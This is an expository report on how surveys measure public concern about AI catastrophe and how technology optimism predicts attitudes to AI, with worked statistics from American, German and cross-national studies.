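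The definition doesn't specify how severe the outcome must be or when it must happen. One student might take "catastrophic outcomes" to mean extinction, and another a stock market crash. A catastrophe is also more likely within a thousand years than within ten. Sources also define P(doom) differently. The abstract of *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of American attitudes, defines it as the probability that AI will take over the world, which could happen without anyone dying.

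Asking people for probabilities creates further difficulties. Some people write 50 when they mean "I have no idea". Others round anything below 1% down to zero, although the difference between one in a thousand and zero matters a great deal when the outcome is extinction. The researcher also has to decide what number counts as concern. A pollster who drew the line at 10% would classify someone who answered 5% as unconcerned, even though a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

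### Asking about worry

*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, measured worry about AI, which is easier for people to report than a probability. In June 2023 they recruited 402 American residents aged 18 to 65 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned participants either to chat with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before the survey or to start the survey immediately. The statements included "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Opinions varied, but most participants disagreed with both, and agreement with favourable statements about AI was somewhat higher. Guingrich and Graziano concluded that extreme negative attitudes were not the norm.

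Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a greater affinity for technology tended to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. However, their scale measures interest in new technologies and experience with them, not the belief that technology makes the world better. Views of AI's large-scale impact also cover far more than the chance of disaster. The study is therefore evidence that people who enjoy technology think better of AI, but much weaker evidence that they think a catastrophe less likely. Random assignment doesn't strengthen this evidence, because Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to chatbots, not to levels of affinity.

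Worry also depends on temperament. Participants who were more neurotic or lonelier had less favourable views of AI, while agreeable and socially confident people had more favourable ones. An anxious person may worry more about a 1% risk than a calm person does about a 20% risk. If technology optimists are generally cheerful, they could worry less than others who give the same probability of catastrophe.

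*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reported these results in the present tense in March 2026, when the data were almost three years old. Participants had answered about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so their answers can't show how many Americans fear an AI catastrophe now.

### Asking about priorities

Another common approach is to ask whether people agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The wording comes from a 2023 public statement, signed by many AI researchers and company heads, that listed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreeing is easy because the question presupposes a risk, the comparison makes it sound serious, and respondents don't have to give anything up. Even someone who puts the probability at 1% can sensibly agree. The question is therefore likely to classify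 a large share of people as concerned, and it is a weak test of whether they think a catastrophe is at all likely.

Comparing AI with other threats can make concern about AI look low. In a 2018 survey, Americans rated the likelihood and impact of fifteen possible global threats, with each person rating only some of them. On average, they put the chance of "harmful consequences of AI" at 45%, level with synthetic biology and below the other thirteen threats. Natural disasters ranked highest, at 69%. A threat can therefore rank low even when people think it is fairly likely. AI can also fall in the rankings because a war has broken out, even if people are just as concerned about AI as before. The 45% isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, since "harmful consequences" could include almost any harm.

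Any ranking of concerns about AI depends on which concerns are listed. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for reasoning and decision-making, studied 16 concerns about AI with 403 participants. The list included the possibility that AI itself suffers, but left out data centres' energy and water use and the danger of a financial bubble, both of which were becoming more prominent at the time. Adding popular concerns like these can lower extinction's rank even if nobody's opinion of extinction changes.

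### One population, four answers

An invented population of 100 people shows how much the question matters. Half are technology optimists and half are not.

| Group | Optimists | Others | Chance of catastrophe | Worried? | Global priority? | Greatest threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm forecasters | 15 | 0 | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Worriers | 5 | 15 | 1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cautious | 15 | 15 | 1% | No | Yes | No |
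| Alarmed | 5 | 5 | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unconcerned | 10 | 15 | 0% | No | No | No |

In this population, 10% call AI the greatest threat, 25% put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, 30% are worried, and 75% want the risk to be a global priority. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the share of people concerned about AI catastrophe. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and the median is 1%.

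The relation with optimism also depends on the measure. Among the optimists, 20% are worried, against 40% of the others, which supports the claim that optimists are less concerned. But 40% of the optimists give a probability of at least 10%, against 10% of the others, which contradicts it. Equal shares of both groups call AI the greatest threat. The measures may conflict less in real populations than in this example, but a study that measures only worry cannot rule out such a conflict.

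Survey questions also need to specify what kind of AI they are about. The Americans surveyed in 2018 rated their support for developing AI and, separately, for developing machines that could do almost all economically important tasks better than a typical person. Their support for such machines was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. The two answers correlated at 0.61, so they shared a little over a third of their variation. Most catastrophe scenarios involve machines this capable, and a person's opinion of today's chatbots doesn't reliably predict their opinion of such machines.

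### Why support for regulation is a poor substitute

Surveys often ask about regulation, but support for it is not necessarily a sign of concern about catastrophe. Dreksler and colleagues found general public support for careful management of AI, regulation and international governance. People may want rules for AI to protect their jobs or their privacy, or to stop companies from using their photographs. If 80% of a country favours regulation and 10% is alarmed about extinction, at least seven in eight supporters have some other reason.

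In the 2018 American survey, about 82% agreed that AI and robots require careful management, yet the same population rated harm from AI the least likely of the fifteen threats. Such widespread agreement also does little to distinguish people who are frightened of AI from those who are merely cautious.

Support for regulation can understate concern about AI catastrophe as well as overstate it. Someone may put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and still oppose regulation because she expects governments to do it badly or to keep the most dangerous systems for themselves. Dreksler and colleagues found that the public often has little trust in governments or technology companies to manage AI well. If technology optimists dislike regulation in general, they will also oppose regulating AI, however dangerous they believe it to be, and researchers who use support for regulation to measure concern will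 mistake their politics for a lack of concern.

### A minimum set of questions

Five questions would be enough to keep these things apart:

1. **General evaluation.** Overall, do you expect AI to be good or bad for humanity? (Five answers, from very bad to very good.)
2. **Probability of catastrophe.** What is the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause human extinction, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control? (0 to 100%, with decimals and "don't know".)
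3. **Probability of great benefit.** What is the chance that, by 2100, AI will have made human life much better than it is today? (The same scale.)
4. **Worry.** How worried are you about the catastrophe described in question 2? (Five answers, from not at all to extremely.)
5. **Urgency.** How urgent is it to prevent each of these: a catastrophe caused by AI, a nuclear war, a severe pandemic? (A separate rating for each, in random order.)

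The third question identifies people who expect both great benefits and great dangers. The fifth uses separate ratings instead of a ranking, so respondents can rate everything as urgent. If there is room for a sixth question, the most useful one would ask for the chance that a nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, since a respondent who answers 50% for both that and an AI catastrophe is probably guessing.

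Half the sample should answer the worry question before the probability question, so that the researcher can check whether order affects the answers. To test the claim that optimists dismiss catastrophe, the researcher should use the probability as the main outcome. The researcher should report the whole distribution of estimates and not just the mean, which a few very high answers can raise. Dreksler and colleagues found a shortage of good surveys that track opinion over time, so it would be worth repeating the questions every year with identical wording, even if someone later thinks of better questions.

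## How strongly technology optimism predicts AI attitudes in the United States

Americans who think well of science and technology are generally warmer towards AI and somewhat less worried about the harm it may do. The relationship is moderate, and optimism seems more closely related to wanting AI than to being unafraid of it. Most of the evidence comes from two surveys, one by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in 2021 and one by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen in 2024. Neither survey included questions about human extinction.

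### Eight worries about AI

Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. The sample came from a commercial online panel and matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. It was not random, so it may under-represent people who would never join such a panel. Respondents read a one-sentence definition of AI and then rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of its development from 1 (not at all concerned) to 7 (extremely concerned).

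| Possible outcome | Average concern | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake photos and audio influence an election | 5.34 | 57% |
| AI-generated calls or messages trick people out of personal information | 5.26 | 54% |
| AI threatens a job you trained for and enjoy | 4.56 | 39% |
| Kindergarten children come to prefer robot teachers to people | 4.47 | 38% |
| Robots become sentient or conscious | 4.42 | 37% |
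| Predictive software leads to over-policing of some communities | 4.29 | 34% |
| An AI robot recommends your cancer treatment | 4.27 | 33% |
| Robots care for the elderly | 4.00 | 30% |

People worried most about deception. The answers to the eight items correlated strongly enough (Cronbach's alpha was 0.87) for Palm and colleagues to combine them into one concern scale.

Only the item on sentient robots is close to a question about catastrophe, and it doesn't mention danger. Someone could be extremely concerned about sentient robots because she thinks they might suffer. The item is also only one of eight in the scale, so the overall result would be the same if technology optimism were unrelated to it but slightly more strongly related to the other seven.

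Concern about everyday harms is not a measure of concern about catastrophe either. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants, including those who had just read headlines about catastrophic risk, worried much more about AI's present risks than about a future catastrophe.

### Which attitudes go with concern

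Palm and colleagues also asked whether people opposed or supported further development of AI, whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and whether it would have negative or positive effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. People answered each question on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more favourable to AI.

Three of the predictors are attitudes to science and innovation, again on seven-point scales. The innovation principle measures how far respondents agreed that Silicon Valley's innovators "should be given the freedom to innovate and progress". The precautionary principle measures how far they agreed that scientists "should understand all of the problems that might arise" before releasing more AI applications. Trust in science measures where they placed themselves between the view that science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" and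 the view that it replaces old problems with new ones.

The table gives the regression coefficients, with all other predictors held constant. An asterisk marks a coefficient that is not significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone could fairly easily produce one that large.

| Predictor | Concern | Support for development | Benefits outweigh risks | Positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | −0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
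| Precautionary principle | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Trust in science | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Use of an AI tool | −0.26 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Female | 0.27 | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.27 |
| Education | −0.03* | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Income | 0.04 | −0.03* | −0.02* | −0.02* |
| Religiosity | 0.08 | −0.01* | 0.01* | 0.03* |
| Republican | 0.03* | 0.08* | 0.12* | 0.01* |
| Democrat | −0.01* | 0.05* | 0.09* | 0.15* |
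| White | −0.06* | 0.00* | −0.01* | −0.01* |

Two people might differ only in their answers to the innovation item. One answers 2 because she doesn't want Silicon Valley to do whatever it likes, and the other answers 6. The second person's predicted concern is 0.68 points lower on the seven-point scale (4 × 0.17), and their predicted support for developing AI is 1.52 points higher (4 × 0.38). Allowing for sampling error, the gap in concern is probably between 0.4 and 0.9 points.

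The pattern is different for the precautionary item, where moving from 2 to 6 raises predicted concern by 0.88 points but lowers predicted support for development by only 0.28. Cautious people are clearly more worried about AI's harms but hardly less willing to see it developed. Part of the contrast between 0.17 and 0.38 on the innovation item may come from the scales, since single answers usually vary more than averages of eight. But the same effect would make the precautionary item's coefficient larger for support than for concern, and it is much smaller.

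Party identification did not significantly predict any of the four outcomes. The closest to significance was a slight tendency for Democrats to expect more positive effects (*p* = 0.062). Clearer Thinking likewise found no significant relation between political alignment and overall concern in its study of 16 worries about AI. Women, however, scored 0.27 points higher on concern than men who gave the same answers on everything else, about the same as the difference between two people 1.6 points apart on the innovation item.

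### How much of the disagreement the attitudes explain

A highly significant coefficient can still leave most of the variation in concern unexplained. All eleven predictors in Palm and colleagues' regression together account for something like a sixth to a fifth of it. The published fit statistics imply that respondents typically fell about 1.3 points from the concern the model predicted. The standard deviation of the whole concern scale is only slightly larger, at about 1.4 points, judging from the spread of answers to its eight items and their alpha.

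This is more than demographics usually explain. The regression in Clearer Thinking's study explained 8% of the variation in concern, and only being a woman and being spiritual noticeably predicted it. The two studies measured different worries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attitudes to science and innovation have some predictive value that age, sex and schooling don't.

On the same figures, the 0.68-point gap in the example is about half a standard deviation. Suppose the people who answer 2 and the people who answer 6 are otherwise alike and their concern follows a bell curve. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who favours free innovation would be more worried about 35% of the time. A person's view of Silicon Valley therefore predicts their level of concern better than chance, but not by much.

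The individual coefficients could also understate how strongly a broad pro-technology outlook predicts concern, because the regression includes three related attitudes and each coefficient measures only what one adds to the other two. The predicted gap in concern between someone who answers 6 on innovation, 6 on trust in science and 2 on precaution and someone who answers 2, 2 and 6 is 2.24 points (0.68 + 0.68 + 0.88), more than one and a half standard deviations. Few people are likely to answer so consistently. Controlling for chatbot use may hide more of the relation between this outlook and concern.

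Palm and colleagues recorded age but left it out of this regression, which probably biases the result in the other direction. If older Americans trust technology companies less and worry more about AI, some of the difference attributed to the innovation item is a difference between generations.

The coefficient of 0.86 for using an AI tool probably compares users with non-users. The questionnaire had five answers, from never to daily. If 0.86 were the difference for each step, a daily user would be 3.4 points more supportive of AI than an otherwise identical person who had never tried an AI tool, which is over half the length of the scale.

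### Whether these questions measure technology optimism

The innovation item is a flawed measure of technology optimism because it is about AI and makes Silicon Valley's freedom to innovate conditional on "thinking and planning intelligently for any collateral effects of AI". A researcher who thinks AI could be disastrous might agree with the item because she takes the planning condition seriously, while an accelerationist might agree because he supports free innovation and ignores the condition. Grouping these people together probably weakens the item's relationship with concern about AI.

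The relation between wanting to let Silicon Valley get on with AI and supporting AI development may look too strong, because the two are close to being the same opinion. The precautionary item is also about AI, so respondents' worries about AI could easily determine their answers to it. Neither item measures a general outlook on technology, so neither can show that such an outlook shapes views of AI.

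Trust in science is the only one of the three that leaves AI out, so it is the most useful for testing the claim. In the published description, its scale runs from 1 ("definitely overcomes problems") to 7 ("definitely creates new problems"). On that coding, the coefficient of −0.17 would mean that people who think science creates new problems are *less* worried about AI, and the other three coefficients would mean that they are also more supportive of it. Palm and colleagues instead describe people with more trust in science as less concerned and more supportive. Most likely, they reversed the scores before the analysis, or the description swaps the ends of the scale. Their interpretation fits all four outcomes and agrees with earlier research on trust in science, so it is reasonable to accept it.

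Read that way, moving four points towards trust in science goes with 0.68 points less concern and 0.88 points more support. This is the fairest estimate in the survey of what general optimism predicts, but it rests on a single question, which is about science and not specifically about technology.

### Techno-skepticism in 2021

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a better measure of general attitudes, a four-item techno-skepticism scale that doesn't mention AI. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race and region, and 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programmes. Most of the students already worked in computing or engineering, about 12% of them directly in AI.

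Both groups answered questions about whether AI would benefit society and them personally, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government. The questions covered AI in general first, then particular applications: predictive policing, the automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised recommendations and autonomous weapons. Each application had a short description with an argument for it and a worry about it. The description of autonomous weapons mentioned a reckless arms race, which was about the closest the survey came to raising the risk of catastrophe.

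For the public sample, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions fitted together and usually drawn as a diagram with arrows. In their diagram, arrows run from demographic characteristics and four values (techno-skepticism, individualism, egalitarianism and general risk aversion) to perceived benefit, and from all of these to support for using, managing and regulating AI. Software then finds the arrow strengths that best reproduce the relations between the answers.

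In the diagram, techno-skepticism can affect support for AI in two ways. Skeptics may oppose its use directly, or they may oppose it because they expect less benefit from it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a person one standard deviation more skeptical than average scores 0.3 lower on perceived benefit, and that each point of perceived benefit adds 0.5 to support. The indirect effect then lowers that person's support by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, on top of any direct effect. In the actual results, about half of the influence of values and demographics on support for using AI was direct, and about half came through perceived benefit. The researchers chose the direction of the arrows, and they acknowledge that a different diagram could fit the same data.

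People who were more skeptical of technology tended to support using AI less. This pattern generally held across applications, among both the students and the public. Support for managing and regulating AI was related more to political orientation and individualism, and much less to how much benefit people expected.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested how much the four values mattered by refitting the model without the paths from those values to the outcomes. The share of variation the model explained fell from 26% to 11% for perceived benefit to society, from 24% to 9% for careful management, and from 20% to 8% for government regulation. The values therefore explained a good deal of variation that demographics did not. For support for using AI, the share fell only from 47% to 46%, probably because perceived benefit remained in the model and carried most of the same information. These drops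 reflect all four values together, so techno-skepticism accounts for only part of each. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also advise caution about the figure for support for using AI, because of an irregularity in how the model fitted that outcome.

Risk aversion and egalitarianism both tended to go with more support for AI, even though risk aversion usually goes with wariness of new technology. Techno-skepticism therefore isn't simply timidity. The risk aversion scale covered risks in everyday life, and people who dislike those may still welcome a machine that could reduce car accidents.

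Inattentive respondents may have weakened all these relationships, since random answers don't correlate with anything. The researchers expected some inattention in an online survey during the pandemic, and about a quarter of the public sample did poorly on the attention checks. Removing these people made little difference to the results.

### Less sceptical but more in favour of careful management

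The students were about half a standard deviation less techno-sceptical than the public and, as the claim would predict, much keener on AI. On five-point scales, they rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did, its benefit to themselves 1.04 points higher and their support for using it 1.17 points higher. Only about 45% of the public thought that AI would benefit society.

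But the students also supported careful management of AI more strongly, by 0.28 points. The two groups differed by only 0.02 on government regulation. These results do not fit the idea that a favourable view of technology makes people careless about its dangers, since the students, who were less sceptical, would then be expected to see less need for care.

The students also distinguished more sharply between applications than the public, which gave similar answers about almost all of them. The students overwhelmingly supported self-driving cars and AI in medical diagnosis but were wary of autonomous weapons and predictive policing, and they were much more likely than the public to want the government to regulate the last two. They saw slightly less benefit to society than the public did in recommendation systems, which many technology companies depend on.

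The comparison can't isolate the effect of techno-skepticism, because the two groups differed in many other ways. The students were 81% male, against 49% of the public, and they were younger, better paid and further to the left. They had also just spent a term studying AI. In addition, people can support careful management without being concerned about catastrophe. The students do show that enthusiasm for a technology and a wish to control it can rise together.

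The data also predate ChatGPT. Respondents read a definition of AI that mentioned spam filters, factories and online shopping, and nothing in it would have led an ordinary American to think about losing control of AI.

### Fear of the singularity

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2023), Guingrich and Graziano asked Americans about AI taking over the world but did not measure general technology optimism. A smaller study by Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (2025), came closer to addressing the fear of losing control. It asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself.

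Seven statements measured fear. One expressed concern that AI would surpass human intelligence "and become uncontrollable", and another expressed fear for future generations. Respondents also rated AI on four scales, such as one from bad to good, and said whether the thought of the singularity made them feel optimistic.

On average, respondents were mildly favourable to AI and mildly afraid of the singularity. The two attitudes correlated at −0.30 and so shared about 9% of their variation, which made a person's general opinion of AI a poor guide to whether they feared losing control of it. The correlation may even overstate the connection, because one of the four scales used to rate AI ran from dangerous to safe and so partly measured fear.

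Optimism about the singularity was much more strongly correlated with fear of it, at −0.58, which means the two measures shared about a third of their variation. That is hardly surprising, since both sets of questions concern the same event. Coelho and colleagues did not measure general technology optimism, which is much less directly about the singularity than either of these measures.

Coelho and colleagues also fitted a structural equation model. When it controlled for feelings about the singularity, people who feared the singularity more had *more* favourable attitudes to AI, although the simple correlation was clearly negative. Fear and feelings overlap so heavily that the model has to estimate the effect of fear from the few people whose fear and feelings don't match. With only 159 respondents, that estimate is too unreliable to support a conclusion.

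Fear of the singularity had no significant correlation with using AI, being able to program, or political views. However, most of the sample leaned left, so the study provides little evidence about conservatives.

### AI experts and the German public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked about catastrophe more directly in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom were also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each development was, its risk and benefit, and whether it would be positive or negative if it happened. Brauner and colleagues converted all answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

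| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | −78 | −43 |

The experts thought all three developments much less likely than the public did, and they were far more doubtful that AI would destroy humanity. Yet they expected AI to do more in general, giving higher likelihoods than the public across the 71 statements as a whole.

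The likelihoods are ratings on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", not probabilities, and a score of −20 is just below the middle of the scale. An expert who gives extinction a 5% chance and one who gives it no chance would both sensibly choose one of the two lowest points. About 25 experts rated each statement, so their averages could easily be off by ten points or more, but that error is too small to explain most of the gaps.

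The value ratings are also a reason for caution about the public's answers. The public rated the destruction of humanity at −43 on average, which is remarkably mild and about the same as its rating for AI leading to personal loneliness. Many respondents probably reacted quickly to a short sentence and stayed near the middle of the scale, and they may have rated likelihood just as casually.

Brauner and colleagues compared experts with the public and did not group people by their optimism about technology, so their results don't show that optimists dismiss catastrophe. The experts were mostly men, had a median age of 36.5 against the public's 51, and knew far more about how AI works. That knowledge might explain why they doubted that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, whatever they thought of technology in general.

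The study also found that members of the public who saw greater benefits in AI tended to see much smaller risks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts the correlation was only −0.30. The two judgements shared about 41% of their variation among the public and 9% among experts. Enthusiasm for AI is therefore a fairly good sign that a member of the public thinks it safe, but a much weaker sign of what risks an expert sees.

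When judging whether AI's effects would be positive or negative overall, the public also gave benefits about twice as much weight as risks, and the experts gave them about three times as much. Most surveys ask for this kind of overall judgment, so the answers mainly reflect how useful people expect AI to be. Two experts could give the same favourable answer while disagreeing considerably about the danger.

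## Whether the association holds across countries

The American surveys link favourable views of science and technology with favourable views of AI. The best evidence on whether the same is true elsewhere comes from the eighth round of the World Values Survey, which includes both the better-off question about science and technology and a question about AI. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional data from it in an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria, Pakistan and Bolivia.

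Respondents said whether AI is good or bad for humanity. 19,389 said good and 14,414 said bad; after weighting, 57.4% of those who gave either answer said good. Another 4,730 had not heard of AI and 1,963 said they didn't know. This is a crude measure of general opinion about AI, because respondents could not choose a middle answer or say how good or bad they thought it was.

### Predicting who thinks AI is good

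Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model called XGBoost to predict whether each person had answered "good" or "bad" from 287 other pieces of information in the survey. XGBoost adds up the predictions of a series of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They trained the model on 64% of the respondents, used 16% to check it during development, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

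The model had an AUC, or "area under the curve", of 0.769. This means that if you pick at random one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, there is about a 77% chance that the model gives the first person the higher score. Blind guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Without the better-off question, the AUC fell to 0.747, so the model ranked about two fewer pairs in every hundred correctly. The fall was small for the strongest predictor in the survey because the other questions contain some of the same information. People who credit science with improving the world probably also differ in their education and their trust in experts. The model can therefore partly make up for a missing question, and the fall in AUC measures only the information that no other question could replace. By another measure, which divides each prediction among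 the answers that went into it, the better-off question contributed far more than any other.

The remaining predictors do not form a recognisable political outlook. The model predicted higher scores for people who were receptive to decisions by experts, had a university education, used email or were open to immigration. It could predict lower scores for people who had more confidence in their government than their compatriots did.

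Flanders and Nungsari also trained a separate model for each country ten times, using a different random split of the respondents each time. The better-off question was among the ten leading predictors in at least one run in all 24 countries. This is weak evidence of consistency, because two runs for the same country typically shared only about four of their ten leading predictors. The question was also among the ten leading predictors in at least half the runs in 20 countries. This is stronger evidence, because gender, the next most consistent predictor, did so in only five.

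A harder test trained the model on 23 countries and used it to predict opinions in the one left out. The average AUC fell to 0.654. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 0.55, which means that patterns learned from the other countries distinguished people who like AI from people who don't little better than chance.

### Three groups of countries

These four countries also fell into the same group when Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries by their people's values and social circumstances, without using any answers about AI. For each group, the researchers then estimated how optimism about science and technology relates to opinions of AI among people who are alike on ten other measures, including trust in institutions, education and resources, and secular thinking.

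| Group | Countries | Gave an opinion of AI | Favourable, among those with an opinion | Difference per standard deviation of optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 94.2% | 61.0% | +14.3 points |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 87.0% | 57.3% | +8.0 points |
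| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 82.5% | 65.7% | Negative, imprecise |

The third column compares people who gave an opinion with people who had not heard of AI, leaving out the "don't know" answers.

The last column gives average marginal effects from a logistic regression, whose coefficients describe odds. In the secular group, one standard deviation more optimism multiplies the odds of calling AI good by about 2.1. That would raise a 50% chance to 68%, but a 90% chance only to 95%. Because the change varies with the starting point, the average marginal effect is the mean of the effects calculated for each respondent. Two Swedes who differ by one standard deviation in optimism, but are otherwise alike on the model's measures, would differ by about 14 percentage points on average in their chance of calling AI good. "Effect" is a statistical term here and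 doesn't imply that optimism causes the difference.

In the religious-traditional group, the coefficient is negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so there is not enough evidence to conclude that technology optimists in Egypt or Indonesia dislike AI. The evidence that the association differs between the groups is much stronger. The difference remained when Flanders and Nungsari used only questions with enough answers in every country, and when they used only the 16 countries where interviewing began in 2024.

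These four countries have the highest average opinion of AI, but their people are the least optimistic about science and technology. Country averages cannot show whether the people within a country who are more optimistic about science and technology also think better of AI. Where hardly anyone admires science, people may still like AI for other reasons, such as the hope of national development.

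The lead of the four religious-traditional countries also depends on excluding people who had not heard of AI. When they are included, the favourable share is roughly 57% in the secular group, 54% in the religious-traditional group and 50% in the mixed group.

The association may be weak in these countries because people there score lower on access to news and the internet, and so may be less likely to think of AI as a product of science. Many may also have answered almost at random. In the country where prediction worked worst, even a model trained on that country's own respondents had an AUC of only 0.535, as one would expect if many of them had no settled opinion. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

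The groups themselves warrant some caution because the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers made many of their choices after seeing the data. They also disclose that they relied heavily on AI tools to develop methods, write code and draft the paper, although conventional scripts calculated the results from the survey data.

### Why the strongest predictor leaves most variation unexplained

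If 61% of a population think AI is good for humanity, someone one standard deviation above the average in optimism has roughly a 75% chance of agreeing. Even with this 14-point difference, about one in four such optimists thinks it is bad.

The difference also gives a rough estimate of how much variation optimism and the opinion of AI share. When 61% of respondents choose one of two answers, the standard deviation is √(0.61 × 0.39), or about 0.49. Dividing 0.143 by 0.49 gives a correlation of about 0.29, or about 9% of variation shared, in the secular group. The same calculation gives less than 3% in the mixed group. Both figures are approximate because the calculation treats optimism as unrelated to the model's other measures. Optimism can explain this little and still be the strongest of 287 predictors if the others explain even less.

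Broad worldviews predict opinions of AI even less well. Flanders and Nungsari sorted all the respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, again without using the answers about AI. The share who thought AI good for humanity ranged from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists". Three religious profiles were just over 60%, and the most liberal and secular profile was below average, so approval didn't rise steadily from traditional to modern profiles.

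The profiles account for only 0.70% of the variation in opinions. Their averages typically lie about 4 percentage points from the overall average of 57.4%, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.0016, compared with about 0.245 among individuals. Knowing someone's profile would change an estimate of their opinion from 57% to between 49% and 62%. Every profile includes many people who think AI is good and many who think it is bad.

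Within most of the profiles, people who are more optimistic about science have a more favourable opinion of AI, which makes it hard to describe the public as divided into a pro-AI and an anti-AI worldview. Among secular liberals, one standard deviation more optimism is associated with an opinion of AI that is 16.6 points more favourable. The difference is only 4.7 points among traditionalists who belong to many associations. The estimate is small and imprecise in the largest profile, made up of religious people with restrictive moral views and few resources. This profile dominates in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

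### An earlier survey of twenty economies

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, reached similar conclusions from different data. They used a telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Respondents said whether AI had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society, and whether the effects of developments in science on society had been mostly negative, mostly positive or equally both.

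The view of science was again the strongest individual predictor. People one step higher on the three-point scale were 11 percentage points more likely to call AI good, after controlling for sex, age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions, other attitudes to science and science news, and where people lived. One standard deviation is about 0.6 of a step, so the difference per standard deviation is about 7 points, which is close to the figure for the mixed group in the World Values Survey and half the figure for the secular group. A scale with only three answers can't distinguish mild optimists from strong ones, which probably weakens the measured association.

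Rice and Wu report mostly small effects for individual characteristics. They measured these by partial eta squared, the share of the variation a predictor explains after setting aside what the other predictors explain. View of science explained 2.0%, trust in institutions 1.3% and sex 0.8%. Which economy people lived in explained 5.0%, more than any individual characteristic. The share of people who thought AI was good for society was 84.5% in India and 43.4% in France.

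The model classified 70.2% of respondents correctly. About 66% of the people in the analysis had called AI good, so guessing "good" every time would have been nearly as accurate. In India, the model was right 83.4% of the time, and always guessing "good" would have done just as well.

The national results suggest that the association is stronger in some countries than in others. Rice and Wu express it as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a favourable answer rise with each step on the science scale. The ratio was above 1 in all 20 countries, ranging from 1.21 in Malaysia to 2.46 in Sweden. For someone with a 50% chance of answering favourably, one step up the scale would raise that chance to 55% in Malaysia and 71% in Sweden. The survey included six countries from the World Values Survey's secular group, with odds ratios from 1.67 in Japan to 2.46 in Sweden. Malaysia, which had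 the weakest association, was the only country from the mixed group.

The published table marks the association as statistically significant in every economy except Italy. Italy's asterisk may have been left out by mistake, because its odds ratio of 1.98 was above average and France's much lower ratio was significant with almost the same number of respondents.

The survey did not include Africa, the Middle East, Bangladesh or Indonesia, so it provides no evidence for or against the weak result in the religious-traditional group. The association looks reliable in the countries where most polling on AI takes place, but it is still unclear whether it holds in much of the Muslim world.

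### Undecided respondents, translations and dates

Both analyses leave out people who didn't choose between good and bad. Rice and Wu excluded the 14.2% who volunteered "both" or "neither", didn't know or refused to answer. Their main analysis also leaves out people with missing answers to other questions, so it covers 22,397 people and omits nearly a third of the sample. Excluding those who said "both" is a particular loss, because they may combine high hopes for AI with serious fears.

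Many people who have to choose between two answers about AI would probably say "both" if they could. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, allows people to say that the growing use of AI in daily life makes them equally concerned and excited. A median of 42% chose this answer, against 34% who were more concerned and 16% who were more excited.

Survey answers could make optimism look more important than it is, because people who are undecided about AI may fall back on their general feeling about technology, especially if they have just expressed it. In the Greek version of the survey, diaNEOsis' *WVS 2025 Questionnaire* (2025), only two questions about climate change separate the question about AI from the one about whether science and technology have made the world better off. Interviewers also do not read out the option of not having heard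 of AI, so some Greeks who knew nothing about it may have picked an answer anyway.

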